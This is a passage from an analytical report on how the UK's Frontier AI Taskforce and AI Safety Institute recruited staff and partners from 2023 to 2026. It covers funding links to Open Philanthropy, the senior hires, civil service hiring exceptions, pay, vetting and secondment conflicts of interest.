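The calculation can't be extended to February 2024 because the names of the other partners were not published. Assuming there were exactly 20 partners, the share with an Open Philanthropy grant would have fallen to 30 per cent if none of the nine newcomers had one, and risen to 75 per cent if all of them did.

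### What a grant shows about the organisation that received it

A grant shows that the funder liked the work, but not that the recipient shares the funder's philosophy or that the funder had any say in the findings. Before 2023, very little government money went to research on losing control of AI, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest private funder. Any government that wanted experienced help with that problem would have ended up with a list full of Open Philanthropy grantees.

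This makes the 55 per cent figure less suspicious, but Open Philanthropy's influence is still a concern. For years it had been deciding which safety organisations could afford to hire and which ideas got tested, and those decisions shaped the field from which Hogarth chose partners. A funder can influence a government's research agenda this way without contacting an official, because the risks it cares about are the ones with experts ready to start work, and a conflict-of-interest form would not reveal that influence.

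How much a grant matters also depends on how badly the recipient needs it. Open Philanthropy provided most of Redwood's money in its early years, and Redwood would have struggled to survive without it. RAND is a large institution that gets most of its money from American government contracts. Losing Open Philanthropy's support would have hurt particular projects, including some on AI, but would not have threatened the organisation.

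Where a safety nonprofit does have a financial incentive, it is usually to sound the alarm, because frightening results make its work seem more urgent and help it raise money. Labs have the opposite incentive because they want their models to look safe, and a government could reasonably use each to check the other. But the two are not fully separate. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, were early investors in Anthropic, and ARC Evals needed the labs' permission to test their models.

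The best way to tell whether funding has biased an organisation's judgement is to read what it publishes. In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, whom Hogarth had named as one of the taskforce's contacts at RAND, and his colleagues released a study on whether language models helped teams plan a biological attack. They found no significant difference between the plans of teams that had used a model and those of teams that had not. RAND published this result even though it could make it harder to raise money on the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons. One study cannot show that every grantee is unbiased, but it is better evidence about RAND's judgement than the grant is.

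Funding also doesn't reliably show what people were worried about. The Collective Intelligence Project, which the press count seems to include, did not work mainly on extinction risk. Its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, study how the public can have more say over new technology. They joined the taskforce on secondment, remaining on their own organisation's staff, to design tests of AI's effects on society.

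Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems, where a fault can kill people. Engineers in that field ask how a particular system could fail in a particular setting, which is different from estimating whether a future model might escape control.

Siddarth, Huang and Khlaaf gave the taskforce a wider range of views than its critics' funding count implied, but did less to widen its professional connections. Even the partners least concerned with extinction had worked with the companies whose models the taskforce was about to test. Khlaaf had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model, Codex, while she worked at the company, and the Collective Intelligence Project had just worked with Anthropic to draw up a set of principles for a chatbot from public suggestions.

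## Recruiting the research team, June 2023 to May 2024

The taskforce needed its own staff to run tests, though advisers and partner organisations could help design them. It had one AI researcher in June 2023 and more than 30 by May 2024. Hogarth looked for researchers through an online form, personal contacts and job adverts, and tracked his progress by adding up the recruits' years of experience.

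### An online form and who saw it

Nitarshan Rajkumar, the one researcher, was AI policy adviser to Michelle Donelan, the minister who had personally recruited him, so nobody in the department had the job of testing models. Hogarth later recalled that he and Rajkumar did the taskforce's first hiring together in July.

Hogarth began the search on 18 June, the day the government announced his appointment. In a series of Twitter posts, he invited any "AI specialist or safety researcher" in the world to get in touch through a Google form. The form asked which technical projects the government most needed to do within the next few months to advance AI safety, and what the applicant wanted to do on them. It mentioned experience of testing or training language models, and of researching their effects on society. Hogarth repeated the appeal in an article for *The Times*.

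Hogarth also wrote that the taskforce had "£100m to spend on AI safety". That was narrower than the brief ministers had given in April. On 18 June the government was still promising that the taskforce would seize the opportunities of foundation models as well as research their safety. The plan may already have changed, or Hogarth may have been simplifying it for the people he wanted to hire. Either way, safety researchers who read his posts would have expected a bigger safety budget than ministers had publicly promised.

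That same morning, the user ojorgensen (2023) copied the call to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force*. The user had no connection with the taskforce, but pointed out that Hogarth had written the "God-like AI" essay and "seems to take X-risks [existential risks] from AI seriously". That afternoon Matt Clifford, who writes on his website that he led the design work for the taskforce, replied with a new link because the form had moved.

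So at least one of the people building the taskforce knew that effective altruists were reading the call, and helped them answer it. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Clifford only corrected a link to a form that anyone could fill in, and it is not public how many people applied or were hired through it. The forum post is better evidence of who was likely to apply. People who agreed with Hogarth's essay had more reason to want to work for him than researchers who thought talk of extinction was a distraction.

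Clifford reportedly also appealed for recruits at the Effective Altruism Global conference in London in June 2023, but at least the date is wrong. *EA Organization Updates April 2023* (2023), a round-up of news from the movement's organisations, gives the conference dates as 19 to 21 May, a month before the form existed. Clifford could have talked about the taskforce there, as ministers had announced it in April, but his forum reply is firmer evidence of contact with the movement.

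Personal contacts helped too. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, Hogarth described a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he learned that AI researchers had been urging people they knew to join. Others had been "spending their goodwill with company leaders" to promote the taskforce's work. He did not name these supporters or their employers, but some evidently had influence inside AI companies. They may have been acting from public spirit, but people tend to recommend friends and former colleagues, and a team that grows by recommendation can end up with much the same background as its first members.

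The taskforce was also using ordinary job adverts by the autumn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported two openings on LinkedIn, for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer. The research advert asked for candidates who cared about "the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". Effective altruists often talk about the long term, as do many other people, but the rest of the advert was about skill in training, adapting and evaluating current models. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire people who lived near the labs.

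### What the taskforce offered

Hogarth admitted that the government could not match the labs' pay. He wrote that the labs' prestige and how much researchers could learn there also attracted them. But he argued that "we can compete on mission", because this would be the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023, according to Perrigo's *TIME* profile, *Jade Leung* (2024). She told him that decisions about governing AI should belong to a body that represented the public, outside the companies developing it.

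The taskforce also promised researchers the working conditions of a leading lab. In September 2023 it described the companies' commitment as "deep model access", which would leave its researchers free to run the evaluations they wanted. Officials were then still trying to find out what the companies had agreed to. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the government asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow much closer examination than asking the model questions. The labs refused, so officials settled for querying the models on the companies' own computers, which turned out to be enough for the tests they had planned. But a recruit who had expected to study models from the inside, as a lab's own staff could, would have been disappointed.

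Downing Street's data science team provided enough computing power for researchers to start work. For larger experiments, Hogarth advertised Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips planned for the University of Bristol. It had not yet been built when he advertised it in October.

Senior candidates could shape their own jobs. When Geoffrey Irving was deciding whether to leave Google DeepMind, he asked what he would work on if others were already covering evaluations. Someone replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for moving. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he would have more influence in government than on another lab's safety team, and all but one of the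 people he consulted agreed.

Irving also moved partly because safety research inside a lab can speed up AI development. He thought such work was often justified, but he found the trade-off uncomfortable day to day. Someone who leaves a company partly for that reason seems less likely to go easy on it, which bears on the worry about capture. His essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the institute, so he was bound to present the move favourably, but a recruiting essay would be an unlikely place to invent doubts about his previous work.

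### Ollie Ilott and the civil servants

Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's first director, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the small group of officials who manage advice and decisions on home affairs. Before that he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and teams working on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. When Hogarth introduced Ilott in September 2023, he joked that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'" himself, and said Ilott had a reputation for recruiting and building good teams.

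This division of labour was sensible. A researcher from a lab may know how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge without knowing how to get a contract through the Treasury's spending controls or persuade another department to share classified information. Ilott knew how to do both, and he knew the Prime Minister's staff personally. His appointment also meant that a career official ran the organisation from its third month, which weakens the claim that outsiders took over part of the state.

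Officials far outnumbered researchers among the department's AI staff. In February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, answering for DSIT in Parliament, said its AI Policy Directorate and the institute had roughly 200 staff between them. The institute had 23 technical researchers at the time, about one in nine of the total. Many of the other officials worked on regulation or international policy rather than testing, so the total doesn't show how many civil servants the institute employed.

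### The senior hires

Of the five senior research and policy recruits, two came directly from frontier labs, three from universities, and none from nonprofits in the safety community.

| Recruit | Announced | Came from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | University of Oxford | Research director |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | University of Cambridge | Helped plan research before the summit |
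| Jade Leung | October 2023 | OpenAI | Joined the team, and was chief technology officer by May 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | University of Oxford | Research director for societal impacts |

Gal, the taskforce's first research director, led Oxford's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group and kept his post as an associate professor. This let the taskforce recruit a well-known scientist without asking him to give up his career, but it also meant he held two jobs.

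Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, led a research group working on deep learning and AI alignment. Of the five, he had the best-documented financial links to effective altruism. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign group's dossier on the taskforce, lists about $2.3 million in grants to him from funders it associates with the movement, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy. Grants of that size usually pay for a research group's students and equipment. Krueger had also studied under Yoshua Bengio, whom the taskforce announced as an adviser in the same report. AI alignment was a small field, so some overlap of this kind would have been hard to avoid. Krueger stayed for about six months and then returned to academic work and advocacy.

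Leung's expertise was in policy. At OpenAI she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks), covering regulation, international agreements and the safety procedures for OpenAI's next models. Her Oxford doctorate was also on AI governance. The institute needed someone who understood how a lab decides whether a model is safe to release, though she seems an unusual choice for chief technology officer. Perrigo reported that she also did much of the work of staffing the institute.

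Irving was the most sought-after of them. In the July hiring round, a candidate had told Hogarth that he might find some good people but doubted he would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving had helped lead a Google team that worked on proving mathematical theorems with neural networks, and had then led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He was best known for an idea called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise a good answer that would have been too hard to find or check alone. The institute announced his appointment on 5 February, but he did not start until April.

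Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, studied how minds learn and make decisions. He was to lead the work on AI's effects on people and society. The institute had announced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms, as a research director in that area, but by February they had agreed that she would not take up the role in that form. Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. At least three of the five, Summerfield, Leung and Irving, had worked for or with a frontier lab, which suggests that the labs were a more important source of senior people than the effective altruist nonprofits.

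### What 168 years of experience means

Hogarth promised to hold the taskforce accountable by tracking its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. In February 2024 he called this the "core KPI" (key performance indicator). The four progress reports gave the following figures.

| Date | Combined years of experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, when Hogarth arrived | 3 | 1 |
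| September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |

Dividing 168 years by 23 researchers gives an average of 7.3 years. An average recruit would have started in about autumn 2016, before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, existed. Very few people had worked on frontier AI, in the government's sense of the term, for that long, so the total must have included earlier work in machine learning. Hogarth did not publish a rule for what counted.

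Irving's record shows how much difference such a rule could make. In February 2024 Hogarth credited him with eight years in machine learning, but later that year Irving wrote that he had worked on AI and machine learning for ten. If every researcher's count could rise by the same proportion, the team's total could have been 210 years instead of 168.

The headcount is also uncertain. The AI Security Institute's website describes the 23 as "new" researchers. If they joined the 14 that the department had reported in the autumn, the team would have had about 37 people, with an average of 4.5 years each. But three months later the institute said it had "over 30", an odd way to describe a team that had already reached 37. The 23 were more likely the whole team.

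The autumn figure of 14 comes from a ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary questions. The answer is undated, but it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which places it between early September and early November 2023. Hogarth reported in October that the team's "capacity" had tripled, but the only figure he gave was a rise in combined experience from 50 years to 150. Divided among 14 people, those totals would average 3.6 and 10.7 years each. He could have hired many more people, hired a few very senior ones, or counted experience more generously.

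A team's total years of experience rises with almost any hire, and also as existing staff keep working. If the institute had doubled its team in February by hiring 23 graduates with one year's experience each, the total would have risen from 168 to 191 years, while the average would have fallen from 7.3 to about 4.2. Even without new hires, three months' work by 14 to 23 researchers would have added 3.5 to 5.8 years, a fifth to a third of the 18-year rise that Hogarth reported between November and January.

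The average also doesn't show how experience was spread across the team. Five veterans with 20 years each and 18 recruits with just under four each would also total 168 years. That team would depend heavily on its veterans and work very differently from a team of 23 people in mid-career.

The measure had some value early on because it gave more weight to experienced hires than a headcount would have, and it helped convince other senior researchers that they would have colleagues worth joining. But it did not measure whether the team had the right mix of skills. A virologist with 20 years in the laboratory could be essential to a test for biological weapons but would have added nothing to the total. A team whose members had all worked at the same lab and agreed about which dangers mattered would have scored as well as a team drawn from 20 places.

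Hogarth's main measure of success was an especially poor guide to independence. Most experience with the largest models was available only inside frontier labs, so hiring a former lab employee raised the total more than hiring most academics would. The former employee was also more likely to have a conflict of interest, such as friends at the lab or perhaps shares in it.

The fourth report gave a headcount but dropped the figure for combined experience, and Hogarth did not explain why. By then, growth in combined experience had slowed from about 100 years added in seven weeks to 18 added in three months.

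### The other researchers

In September 2023, Hogarth named five past employers of the team's researchers. Three belonged to the safety community: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The others were DeepMind and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

The list does not show that three fifths of the team came from the safety community, because it named employers rather than people. The team could have had one researcher from Redwood and six from Microsoft, or the reverse. "Experience" could mean anything from a summer internship to a long career. Hogarth was using the list to impress potential applicants, so he had a reason to leave out less famous employers.

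The list shows that former staff of Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety joined the taskforce while both organisations were also working with it from outside, an overlap he did not discuss. Those recruits would have been well placed to judge their former colleagues' work, but less so to judge whether someone else could do it better.

The official reports do not name most of the early researchers. Gal, Leung, Irving and Summerfield made up the research leadership. Even if all four were among the 23 researchers in February 2024, the report did not name the other 19, or 83 per cent of the team. By May at least 26 researchers were unnamed. Some have identified themselves on their own web pages or as authors of papers, but no complete list is public, so nobody outside government can work out what share of the first team came from labs, universities or organisations funded by effective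 altruists.

There are good reasons not to name junior staff who test whether models can help with weapons. But the institute could have published how many researchers came from each type of employer without identifying anyone, and that would have been far more useful to Parliament than their combined years of experience.

Some later hires are easier to trace. From 2024 the institute filled certain specialist posts without open competition, under exceptions granted by the Civil Service Commission. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for better-paid posts (Civil Service Commission, *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). Its list of such hires for 2025, *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), gives names, job titles and length of appointment. The institute's entries include a software engineering manager, a lead research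 engineer for societal impacts and a chief information security officer, each appointed for 24 months. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) names at least 40 contributors. A reader could look up where all these people had worked before, but they were the institute's staff two years after the first recruitment drive, and some of the original team may have left by then.

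### From 30 researchers to more than 100

In February 2024 Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The institute had 23 at the time and just over 30 by 20 May, an increase of about two a month. At that pace it would have had about 45 by the end of the year, short of the target. It is unclear whether hiring sped up after May. Ilott and Leung did not give a headcount when they reviewed the institute's first year in November.

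In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute for assembling an "impressive and growing" team and wanted the next government to let it recruit the staff it needed, Research Professional News reported. *TIME* was equally complimentary in January 2025. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited the institute with bringing top technical talent into government on lower pay than the private sector offered. Their evidence was an article by the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that helped design the hiring scheme, describing the scheme's success.

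*Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, gave a total of about 200 staff, including more than 100 technical staff. The technical staff alone were over four times as numerous as the research team of February 2024, if "technical staff" means roughly what "technical researchers" did. A month before the advert, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported only about 100 employees, probably because it counted only technical staff.

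The newspaper described those employees as coming from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and did not mention safety nonprofits. The AI Security Institute now advertises senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Hogarth's publicity in 2023 had also named Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. This may reflect a change in who works there, or only in which names the institute thinks will attract applicants. The interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. Xander Davies, who led the team that tries to break models' safeguards, was a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who had turned down the technology industry in San Francisco.

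The pitch had hardly changed by November 2026, when the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offered recruits an important mission, early access to models and plenty of computing power. It also promised freedom from "product pressure", which a government can offer more easily than a lab can.

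## Civil service rules on hiring, pay and secondment

The institute's employees are civil servants, and the law normally requires the government to choose civil servants through a public competition. The institute's managers thought competitions were too slow for hiring the researchers they wanted. From 2024 they filled many technical jobs under exceptions to this requirement, at about double the basic pay for the grade. The government also borrowed staff from other organisations on secondment, which has separate rules and has drawn criticism.

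### Open competition and the exceptions to it

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires selection "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets that phrase for departments in its *Recruitment Principles 2018*, which define merit as appointing the best available person, judged against published criteria. Under these principles, a competition is fair if the assessors are impartial and treat every candidate consistently, and open if the department advertises the job and lets anyone apply.

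A panel of at least two people ranks the acceptable candidates, and the department must offer the job to the top one. Panel members have to declare any conflict of interest, including whether they already know an applicant. A candidate who thinks the rules were broken can complain to the department and then to the Commission.

Civil Service World's *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps* reported that hiring under the recruitment principles could often take months. Some of that delay comes from departments' own habits, because the principles set no minimum advertising period and do not require an interview.

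Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission allow exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments when the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition. Exception 3 covers secondments. Exception 4 covers highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks and that a competition would probably not find in time. The normal limit for all three is two years.

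Departments can usually approve an exception themselves. They need the Commission's agreement to keep someone beyond two years, to use a second exception for the same person within 12 months, or to pay at least the minimum salary for a director, which was £97,000 in 2023. The salary rule applies at every grade, so it covers well-paid engineers with no management duties.

Exceptions to recruitment on merit are common. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024) reported 6,977 across government in 2023–24. Kate Owen, chief executive of the Civil Service Commission, gave AI as an example of a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". People appointed this way are still civil servants, Owen explained in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, and the Civil Service Code binds them to honesty, integrity, objectivity and impartiality. The department, not the Commission, is responsible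 for checking their backgrounds.

### Permission in advance

The institute approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024. It wanted to hire people whom many employers were pursuing and who, according to the Commission, were used to starting a job about a week after applying. That is hard to believe as a norm for senior researchers, who have to work notice periods. But a lab can probably make an offer within a week, and a department that needs months to decide will lose candidates to it.

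DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the roles needed AI skills that could not be found elsewhere in government. In response, the Commission tried out what it calls class approvals. It normally considers each highly paid appointment separately. Under a class approval, it agrees to a set number of appointments before the department knows who will fill them, as long as the jobs and the selection process meet agreed conditions.

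For the institute, those conditions covered the type of role and required both technical and behavioural interviews. DSIT had to report on the people it appointed. Once the Commission was satisfied with the reports, it increased the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

Jade Leung said the process had let the institute compete for sought-after specialists, and Owen said the Commission had helped by applying its rules flexibly, "not by lowering standards". Both were describing their own work. The Commission's account gives no figures for how many posts it approved, how long hiring took or how many candidates still went elsewhere. The institute grew quickly afterwards, but it was already growing before the scheme.

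### Who appears on the published lists

The earliest list in the Civil Service Commission's index of senior exceptions, *Exceptions at and above Payband 2*, covers April to September 2024, so the lists do not show how the taskforce appointed its first researchers in 2023.

In response to a freedom of information request, DSIT listed the people it had appointed by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024. The table has 15 entries, although the total stated above it is 14. Five of the entries were technical staff at the institute, one a Grade 7 and four Senior Executive Officers. DSIT withheld their names because these are middle-ranking grades. In an earlier reply, DSIT had described its recent number of exceptions as typical and cited the institute's short-term technical appointments as an example of why it needed exceptions.

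There is more public information about the best-paid recruits. For April to September 2025, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people across government, 15 of whom worked for the institute. All 15 were temporary appointments under Exception 1. The other 18 were secondees, mostly lawyers on loan to the competition regulator, so the institute was the only body on the list using advance permission to hire people directly. The true number may be higher, because the Commission leaves out anyone whose name is confidential.

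The 15 included the heads of testing and alignment and several researchers, and probably few people could do those jobs. The claim that nobody suitable existed elsewhere in government is weaker for six others: a programme manager, a chief information security officer, and software engineers or their managers. Government already employs people in all of these professions, although the institute may have needed ones with AI experience.

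The choice of exception is also odd. DSIT had argued that the skills were scarce, which is the purpose of Exception 4, but it used Exception 1, which depends on urgency or a short job. Urgency was a strong argument in the summer of 2023, with a summit a few months away, but by 2025 the institute was a long-term body with years of work planned. The choice probably made little practical difference, since both exceptions have the same time limit and departments rarely use Exception 4. Exception 4 accounted for five of the 461 requests in the Civil Service Commission's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025).

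The two-year limit is not very strict either. That year departments made 233 requests to keep staff below director level for more than two years or beyond an agreed term. The Commission approved 216 in full and refused four. Across all 461 requests, it refused eight and approved 32 in part. Officials may drop their weakest cases before applying, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the Commission was lax. But a department with a reasonable case could expect to get what it asked for.

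Exceptions became controversial in the summer of 2024, after the new government appointed several people with links to the Labour Party. The head of the Commission told departments that she would review the appointments they had approved themselves since 1 July, a period that included the institute's five appointments (Stuart, 2024). The Commission was "largely satisfied", but found that departments had not fully justified some appointments, or had not explained their length. It recommended that departments record on their forms how they had found each person, and consider conflicts of interest thoroughly. Information on those two points would help most in judging the institute's early recruitment. When the Commission checked again from December 2025, about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them, according to the Commission's *Exceptions*.

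The Commission also audited DSIT's recruitment in 2024–25 and rated it "fair", the second of four grades. Such audits examined six recruitment campaigns and six exceptions from the whole department, so this one may not have covered the institute.

### Pay

The institute's first adverts, in November 2023, offered salaries of £85,000 to £135,000. The Stack compared this with an average of about £39,000 for a civil servant in London. A closer comparison is an ordinary job in DSIT's AI group at Grade 7, the level of an experienced policy official. The AI Security Institute's *Delivery Manager* advert offered £58,040 to £64,995 for such a job in London.

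The AI Safety Institute paid more by adding an allowance to base pay. In DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024), an advert for someone to design testing software, the minimum salary was £85,000, made up of £42,495 in base pay and a £42,505 allowance. In another advert that year, the institute offered up to £135,000, of which £66,230 was allowance. The allowance roughly doubled a recruit's pay without changing their grade, so DSIT did not have to raise pay for everyone else at that grade.

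| Post | Advertised pay | Includes technical allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery manager in DSIT's AI group, London | £58,040–£64,995 | No |
| UX engineer, 2024 | £85,000–£115,000 | Yes |
| More senior technical post, 2024 | Up to £135,000 | Yes |
| Deputy director for talent and operations | £81,000–£117,800 | No |
| Director, 2026 | £100,000–£162,500 | No |

The allowance does not count towards a pension. DSIT contributed £11,473 a year to the UX engineer's pension, 27 per cent of the base pay. The same percentage of the full £85,000 would have been £22,950. A generous pension is one of the main attractions of a civil service job, but the institute's technical staff get about half the pension contribution that their total pay would suggest.

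The allowance also meant that some engineers were paid more than their managers. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert offered up to £117,800 for a senior civil servant who would help recruit those engineers. The director's maximum salary in 2026 was £162,500, the same as the maximum for that pay band in the Cabinet Office's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2023/24 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework*. Ministers had put off changes to the maximums while they waited for a wider review, according to the UK government's *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service pay award 2025/26*.

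Frontier labs could still pay far more. The Stack cited a 2018 report that OpenAI had paid a researcher more than $1 million. The institute's top technical salary of £135,000 was worth about $170,000 at $1.25 to the pound, or about a sixth as much. The OpenAI figure was for a top researcher and was five years old when the institute began hiring, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer gave up by joining. But the institute was also trying to hire top researchers. In 2026 AISI, as the institute calls itself, was advertising a £44,620 job working on pay and retention because its labour market "looks very different from most of the Civil Service".

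### Nationality and vetting

The civil service restricts many jobs by nationality, which would have ruled out much of the field. The institute has an exemption for technical roles, for which it can hire "almost all nationalities" and sponsor visas, according to AISI's *Careers* page. Staff in other roles must meet the normal rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having a permanent right to live in Britain. The institute could therefore recruit an American from a lab in San Francisco to test models, but not to run its policy team.

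Some jobs, though not all, also require security vetting. The Counter-Terrorism Check and the more thorough Security Check usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, for regular access to the most secret material, usually requires ten. A researcher who has just left a Californian lab may therefore be unable to see intelligence about who is trying to misuse frontier models, despite knowing a great deal about the models themselves. The institute needs people who can see that intelligence, which helps to explain why it also recruits from the intelligence agencies. In 2026 the AI Security Institute required the Security Check for its next director.

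Vetting mainly looks for people whom a hostile state or a criminal could bribe, blackmail or recruit. It does little about the worry that recruits are too close to the labs, because someone could pass easily and still be the wrong person to assess a former employer's model. DSIT had to handle that problem through declarations of interest.

### Secondment

A secondee stays on another organisation's staff and normally goes back to it. The home organisation may keep paying the salary, or the department may cover some or all of it. If the full-time salary reaches the director threshold, the department needs the Commission's approval, whoever pays. This is sensible because a secondee paid entirely by the home organisation still depends on it.

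Secondments made up 227 of the 461 exception requests in 2024–25, and 68 per cent of the requests at director-level pay. The Civil Service Commission counts them as exceptions even when a department has chosen the secondee through a competition. Its *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) list for October 2025 includes eight people at DSIT, among them advisers on AI for science and on robotics, but identifies none at the institute.

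The standard agreement for incoming secondees, reproduced in Law Insider's *Appendix 2* (2020), treats a secondment as an appointment to a civil service post, so the Civil Service Code applies. The Code forbids secondees to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave, and the Official Secrets Act makes disclosing some sensitive material a crime. Secondees also owe a duty of confidence to their own employer. These rules protect documents and test results, but an employer can still benefit when a member of staff returns knowing which arguments officials find persuasive.

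### The plan to second Jess Whittlestone

In August 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, reported that its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was about to join DSIT one day a week to help with AI policy before the Bletchley summit. She was already advising several of the department's policy teams informally. No public record confirms that the secondment went ahead. If it had begun on 1 September, she would have worked about nine days there before the summit opened.

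Whittlestone was well qualified. She had been deputy director of a Cambridge research programme on AI, as GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* records, and had co-written papers on testing models for extreme risks and on regulating frontier AI. The second paper is also the main reason to worry about the placement. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it, and it explored licensing the most powerful models. Her think tank had presented it in Downing Street that summer to the Prime Minister's AI advisers and two senior DSIT officials, so she would have been helping officials form a policy on which her employer was already lobbying them. The think tank's main funder was Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, through his Survival and Flourishing Fund.

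Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had objected to such placements. He described a push to move people directly from existential risk organisations into policymaking jobs, and said he had expressed reservations about their attempts to get staff seconded. "We can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars", he argued, while having such deep connections to the bodies they wanted to regulate. Kemp was criticising his own field, and Whittlestone's Cambridge programme had been partly based at his centre.

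Whittlestone replied that she shared the concern about AI companies dominating the debate. She said she had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, and that policy needed a range of perspectives. TIME's profile of her gives this some support. It placed her in neither the camp that trusts AI companies nor the camp that distrusts them, and reported that she was alert to the conflicts of interest of safety researchers who work in industry.

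Her reply answers the fear that companies would write the rules well, because someone from a think tank is a better counterweight to OpenAI than another person from OpenAI. But it does not fully answer Kemp, who was also asking whether a group that campaigns for a policy should have an employee inside the department that decides it. A secondee from a trade union or a car manufacturer would raise the same question, however honest they were.

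The informal advice deserved at least as much criticism as the planned secondment. An outside adviser with no contract has no duties under the Civil Service Code, and the department may keep no record of what it asked her or what she recommended. A secondment would have given her formal duties and a manager. The public would probably not have learned much from it, because a secondment at a think tank salary below £97,000 a year (full-time equivalent) would not have needed the Commission's approval. DSIT could have solved most of the problem by publishing her name, her employer and the subjects she was working on, and by keeping her away from the licensing proposal.

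### What the institute gained and lost by hiring faster

Managers could not appoint whomever they liked under an exception. Early in 2024 WiredGov carried notices for several of the institute's jobs, including the head of its work on loss of control, with links to the civil service's public jobs website. The UX engineer's post had a public advert and a closing date, even though DSIT described the contract as "Temporary (not fair and open)". Applicants for technical jobs now send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews. This process would make it hard for a candidate with excellent contacts but poor skills to get a job.

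The tests are less useful for choosing between several candidates who are all good enough. An interviewer might then prefer a former colleague, or someone who shares the interviewer's view of which dangers matter most. Open competition has specific protections against this, but the institute does not have to use them when it hires by exception. Nor does it have to rank candidates, so it can take the first good one instead of the best. It tells applicants that it will "tailor this process as needed for each role and candidate", whereas the Commission's principles require consistency. Anyone it rejects for a job filled by exception has no right to complain to the Commission, which accepts complaints only about competitions.

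Some of this was due to the need to hire quickly. The principles allow rolling recruitment, in which a department keeps a job open and appoints people as they apply, but by the end it must not have appointed anyone who did worse than someone it rejected. A department that has to make offers within days can't guarantee that, because it doesn't know who will apply next month. An exception was the reasonable choice for the first researchers, since the summit was approaching and labs were bidding for the same people.

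Other protections would have taken almost no time. Interviewers can declare in a few minutes that they know a candidate, and they can score everyone against the same criteria. The declaration was probably the most valuable protection, because the field was small and researchers had been urging people they knew to apply. In its account of the institute's conditions, the Commission mentions interviews, reporting and monitoring, but not declarations of this kind.

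The case for exceptions also weakened as the institute grew. By 2025 it was hiring software engineers often enough to hold a competition every few months and keep a reserve list of good candidates, which the principles allow departments to use for up to a year. When the institute needed a new director in June 2026, DSIT ran a full open competition.

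## Staff who came from AI companies: shares, past employers and recusal

A researcher could join the institute while owning shares in a company whose next model the institute was about to test. Hogarth gave up his shares in such companies under terms that DSIT eventually published. Civil servants on the research staff also have to declare their shares, and DSIT could order them to sell, but their declarations normally stay private.

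### Shares that are hard to sell

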